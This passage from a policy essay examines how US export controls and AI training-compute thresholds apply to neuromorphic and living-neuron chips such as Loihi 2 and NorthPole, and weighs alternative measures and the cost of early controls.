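Under a strict reading, sending one Loihi 2 chip to a Chinese university could therefore require a licence, even though the chip's TPP is under a hundredth of the H100's. *Classification Details* lists two exceptions for 4A004, one for low-value shipments and one for shipments to certain countries, but neither applies to China. A note in BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2012) also gives a chip designed for a specific function in other equipment the status of that equipment, so a neuromorphic chip designed only for a hearing aid would be treated as part of a hearing aid.

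These entries let BIS control neuromorphic hardware without new legislation. But they are a poor basis for policy because they cover both a student's four-neuron learning circuit and a machine with billions of neurons.

### Rules based on the factory

BIS does not rely on TPP alone, because TPP is hard to check. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that customers may misstate a chip's performance and that contracts can prevent a foundry from examining the design. Even with the design file, performance can be difficult to work out. BIS therefore preferred facts that manufacturers can verify, such as the process node and the number of transistors.

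The resulting rule presumes that an advanced logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below for an outside designer falls under 3A090.a. A foundry can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the options for designers in countries that face licence requirements.

This approach suits neuromorphic chips better than TPP does because it doesn't require a rule for counting spikes. If a Chinese company asked TSMC to make a copy of NorthPole at 12 nanometres, TSMC would need a licence no matter how low the chip's score was. But most neuromorphic chips use processes of 22 nanometres or older, which the presumption does not cover.

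The limit of 12 million TPP on remote access has a similar gap, since Morrison Foerster's list of covered items includes only chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090, and related items. A data centre with 7,500 NorthPole cards would have 12 million TPP, but none of it would count towards the limit if the cards stayed outside 3A090. The cards would have 1,440 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total, enough to store almost three copies of a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter.

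That example is hypothetical, because nobody rents out NorthPole at this scale. A data centre of Loihi 2 chips would be even less useful. Each chip has a TPP of 139, so reaching 12 million TPP would take about 86,000 chips, or 75 Hala Points.

### Thresholds on training compute

Other rules apply to the model instead of the chip and are based on the total arithmetic used in training. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same 10²⁶ threshold to control exports of unpublished model weights, but Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule removed that control.

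Kashif and colleagues argue that capable neuromorphic systems could stay under such thresholds. Regulators use FLOP as a proxy for capability, they say, but a neuromorphic chip computes with spikes and may do a task with very few FLOP. Kashif and colleagues make the same criticism of export controls, which they say "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips".

Regulators usually assume that developers train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. An auditor can inspect the frozen weights and ask what data went into them. A chip that learns while it works never freezes its weights. They may change from one week to the next, and the chip may have learned from whatever its sensors picked up, including data about people who never agreed to it.

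Kashif and colleagues are right about chip controls, as Loihi 2's score shows, but their case against training thresholds is weaker. Their main evidence is NorthPole's efficiency in running a language model, but running a model does not count towards its training compute, and NorthPole cannot train one. Existing spiking language models, such as SpikingBrain, were trained almost entirely on GPUs, where developers can count FLOP in the usual way. When a spiking model is converted from an existing one, a regulator would only have to add the compute used to train the original to the compute used to convert it.

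Whether a compute threshold covers a spiking network also depends on which operations it counts. The 2023 executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and California copied that phrase into its 2025 law on frontier models. This wording would cover a spiking network trained on Loihi 2, because adding an integer weight to a neuron's potential is an integer operation. The EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations, so the argument that spiking networks escape compute thresholds is stronger there. But the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the estimated energy used in training.

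### Converting spikes into FLOP

A regulator who wanted one threshold for both kinds of hardware would need a way to convert between spikes and FLOP. The earlier example layer, with a million connections, four time steps per input and 5 per cent of the neurons firing at each step, shows why this conversion is difficult.

- Counting only the additions that spikes cause gives 200,000 operations.
- Counting what an ordinary network of the same shape would do gives 2 million, a multiplication and an addition for each connection.
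- Counting a multiplication and an addition for every connection at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives, gives 8 million.

These figures differ by a factor of 40 for the same layer and output. The first is the easiest to measure, since a chip can count its own spikes, and it describes the work done. But by this count, a spiking model would reach a given ability with a tenth of the operations, so 10²⁶ operations for a conventional model would correspond to about 10²⁵ for a spiking one. The ratio also changes with activity, and would fall from ten to two if 25 per cent of the neurons fired.

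The second method is the best choice for a converted network, because the regulator can take the number of connections from the original model. It works less well for a network designed from the start to process a continuous signal, because such a network has no tokens and no obvious conventional equivalent.

The threshold can still be useful even if the conversion between neuromorphic operations and FLOP is imperfect. GPU training has a similar problem, since many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and developers count only the operations the models perform. Regulators already accept that two models trained with the same FLOP can differ greatly in ability. An error of 10 or even 40 times would matter if neuromorphic training came close to the threshold, but it is far below it. At the highest speed Intel reports, Hala Point would need about 160 years to do 10²⁶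 operations and 16 years to do 10²⁵.

Kashif and colleagues propose replacing FLOP with the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard test. That would be a good way to compare products but a poor way to measure danger. If NorthPole and an H100 ran the same model, NorthPole would probably use less energy, but the model would be just as capable. A rule that treated low energy use as a sign of low risk would favour the hardware they worry about missing.

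### Models that keep learning

Learning on the chip is a harder problem, though not because of the amount of compute. A Loihi 2 chip that learned continuously for a year at 17.4 trillion operations per second would do about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a year would take about 18,000 such chips, and they would have to combine what they learned.

The difficulty is that a safety test can go out of date. An inspector might approve a medical device in January that behaves differently by June. Kashif and colleagues suggest a weight-change ratio to detect this:

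ratio = weights changed in a period / total weights

Many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a connection, so a chip could report the share of its connections that have changed without revealing their weights. If 20,000 of a device's 10 million connections change in an hour, the share is 0.2 per cent. A sudden jump to 5 per cent would suggest that the device had met unfamiliar conditions or that somebody had tampered with it.

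The ratio measures how many weights changed, not how much the behaviour changed. Large changes to a few important connections could alter a decision, while tiny changes to millions might have no effect. The ratio is most useful as a signal to repeat the test. It would do little for export controls, because a hostile buyer could switch off the reporting.

Digital neuromorphic chips are also easier to inspect than Kashif and colleagues suggest. They store their weights as ordinary numbers, which an operator can usually read out and save at a chosen moment. Their objection is stronger for analogue chips, whose stored values drift, and strongest for living neurons, whose connections nobody can read.

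### If compute stops mattering

Each technology threatens different premises behind the controls, and a control that replaced a failed one would need something else to measure or withhold.

A method that reached frontier ability with little compute would disprove Premise 1, that frontier AI needs very large compute. Liquid networks have come no closer to this than other small models, but if a successor managed it, restricting chips would achieve little. Governments could instead test whether models can, for instance, break into a company network, and require a licence to export those that can. China's draft export list already takes a similar approach by including models that rank in the world's top ten for certain abilities.

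BIS has controlled a narrow kind of AI by its function before. In January 2020 it placed a temporary control on software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The definition did not mention compute, so it could cover a very small program.

The United States can run capability tests on an American model before export, but it cannot make a Chinese laboratory submit one. Small models are also hard to contain. The 75,000 parameters of the MIT lane-keeping system fit in an email attachment, and US export rules generally do not cover published software. For drones, a government would probably achieve more by restricting sales to known military buyers than by restricting the neural network.

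### If other chips supply the compute

Neuromorphic or in-memory chips that could train or run large models cheaply would disprove Premise 2, that only advanced chips can supply the compute. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, might then be a better measure for export rules than arithmetic speed, because fast memory access is these chips' main advantage.

BIS's December 2024 rule added HBM to the controls. The policy for exporting H200-class chips to China also caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, but the cap covers only DRAM. Because NorthPole has no DRAM for parameters, its bandwidth counts as zero, even though it reads its on-chip memory at 13,000 gigabytes per second, twice the cap.

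Including on-chip memory would create a new problem, because desktop processors would also score highly. One with 16 cores, each reading 128 bytes per cycle from its smallest cache at 4.5 billion cycles a second, reaches about 9,200 gigabytes per second. The measure would also have to account for capacity, because those caches hold less than a megabyte in total and NorthPole's memory holds 192 megabytes.

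BIS could also score systems instead of chips. It already adds up TPP across linked data centres, and it could include chips below the 3A090 thresholds. That would close the NorthPole gap, but it would also count ordinary server processors. Some recent ones include circuits for matrix multiplication and score well over 1,000 TPP, so a cloud company with 10,000 of them could pass 12 million TPP without owning any AI accelerators. A sensible version would count only machines that hold a large model's parameters in fast memory.

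### If the supply chain moves

Premise 3, that a few allied states can block access to the chips, fails if older factories can make the new hardware. BIS wrote in 2025 that exceeding its chip thresholds is "extremely challenging" without American technology, software and tools. Making a 28-nanometre neuromorphic chip without them is much less challenging.

Manufacturing tools are the obvious place to look for a replacement. BIS's 2025 rule lists many of them, including machines that etch deep, narrow holes and software that helps print one layer in several exposures. It also covers certain lithography machines that use light of 193 nanometres or longer and can print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated by a version of the previous section's half-pitch formula with k set at 0.25. An immersion machine, which places water between the lens and the silicon, has an NA of 1.35 and a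 calculated feature size of 36 nanometres. A dry machine with an NA of 0.93 has a calculated size of 52 nanometres, so this control does not cover it.

The dry lithography machine is good enough for the 130-nanometre process behind many memristor chips. Extending export controls to it would harm factories that make parts for cars and washing machines, and would come too late because China already has many of these machines.

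Software for combining chips may be a better target, because neuromorphic chips need to work together in large numbers. The same BIS rule requires a licence to send China software that lays out several pieces of silicon in one package and designs or simulates the silicon and package together. The DarwinWafer team used design software from three American companies, so such restrictions could slow similar projects. But China has its own suppliers of design software, and they would gain customers.

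Restricting complete living-neuron machines and remote access to them would harm medicine less than restricting cell-culture supplies, but it would only delay a country that has competent cell biologists.

### If nobody can measure it

Neuromorphic chips and living neurons both weaken Premise 4, that governments can measure and detect compute, because FLOP does not describe their work. Their low power use could also make them harder to find, though perhaps only slightly. A group of 7,500 NorthPole cards, at 12 million TPP, would fill 26 of IBM's racks and draw about 780 kilowatts, enough to show up on an electricity bill. The 760 H100s with the same total TPP would draw about 970 kilowatts in Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers.

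A thousand CL1s, which compute with living neurons, would use no more electricity than a small factory. But at the rates estimated earlier, they would do far less arithmetic than one H100, so there is not yet much to detect.

Research cooperation might provide more warning than meters would. Chinese and Western teams still publish much of their neuromorphic work, and shared tests such as NeuroBench make their results comparable. Governments that fund this research could ask for results on larger tasks, such as energy per token on a 70-billion-parameter model with many users. They would then see a sudden improvement years before anyone could build enough chips to affect the balance of compute. The method fails if the most successful teams stop publishing, as leading AI laboratories largely have.

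### The cost of controlling research early

Supporters of early controls argue that a government can withhold a technology only before it spreads. Their best example is EUV lithography. The Dutch government blocked ASML from exporting EUV machines to China in 2019, before any had arrived, and this has been one of the most effective export controls. China bought many older lithography machines before the allies restricted them, and it still uses them to make AI chips.

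The United States has also controlled technologies with few practical uses so far. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items, in line with measures by partner countries. It covers quantum computers with at least 34 qubits (their basic units) if they make very few errors, and those with at least 2,000 qubits whatever their error rate. A rule for neuromorphic machines could similarly base its threshold on both the number of connections and the speed at which the machine uses them, which would exempt small research chips.

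Critics reply that early controls can harm the country that imposes them. After the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of military goods in 1999, European manufacturers advertised satellites free of American parts, and American companies lost business. How much of the loss came from the rules is disputed, but Congress loosened them in 2013. Neuromorphic companies are much smaller than satellite makers and less able to absorb such a loss. Kashif and colleagues say production runs are small and design costs are high, and warn that local production or certification requirements would reduce the number of suppliers, raise prices and slow adoption.

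American research could also suffer. In 2018 BIS asked which emerging technologies it should control, and listed AI chips, memory-centred logic and brain-computer interfaces among the possibilities. University associations urged it to keep any controls narrow and protect basic research. Export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, so a professor might need a licence before a Chinese doctoral student could work on a chip. China publishes more chip research than the United States, so American researchers would lose a lot if the exchange stopped.

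The 2018 law that told BIS to control emerging technologies also requires it to consider how controls would affect the development of those technologies in the United States, and whether the controls would work. Controls on neuromorphic chips would work poorly because China already designs its own. A ban on exporting Loihi 2 would keep some useful hardware from Chinese laboratories, but they would still have the Chinese chips Darwin3 and Tianjic.

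BIS has tried to limit the damage to research in other fields. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes how the 2024 rule excluded some sharing with foreign researchers to avoid disrupting ongoing work, and allowed other sharing under a general licence with annual reports. The controls on one group of chipmaking tools cover only equipment designed for volume production. If neuromorphic chips began to compete with GPUs, a similar limit could let laboratories keep exchanging single chips while BIS restricted sales by the thousand.
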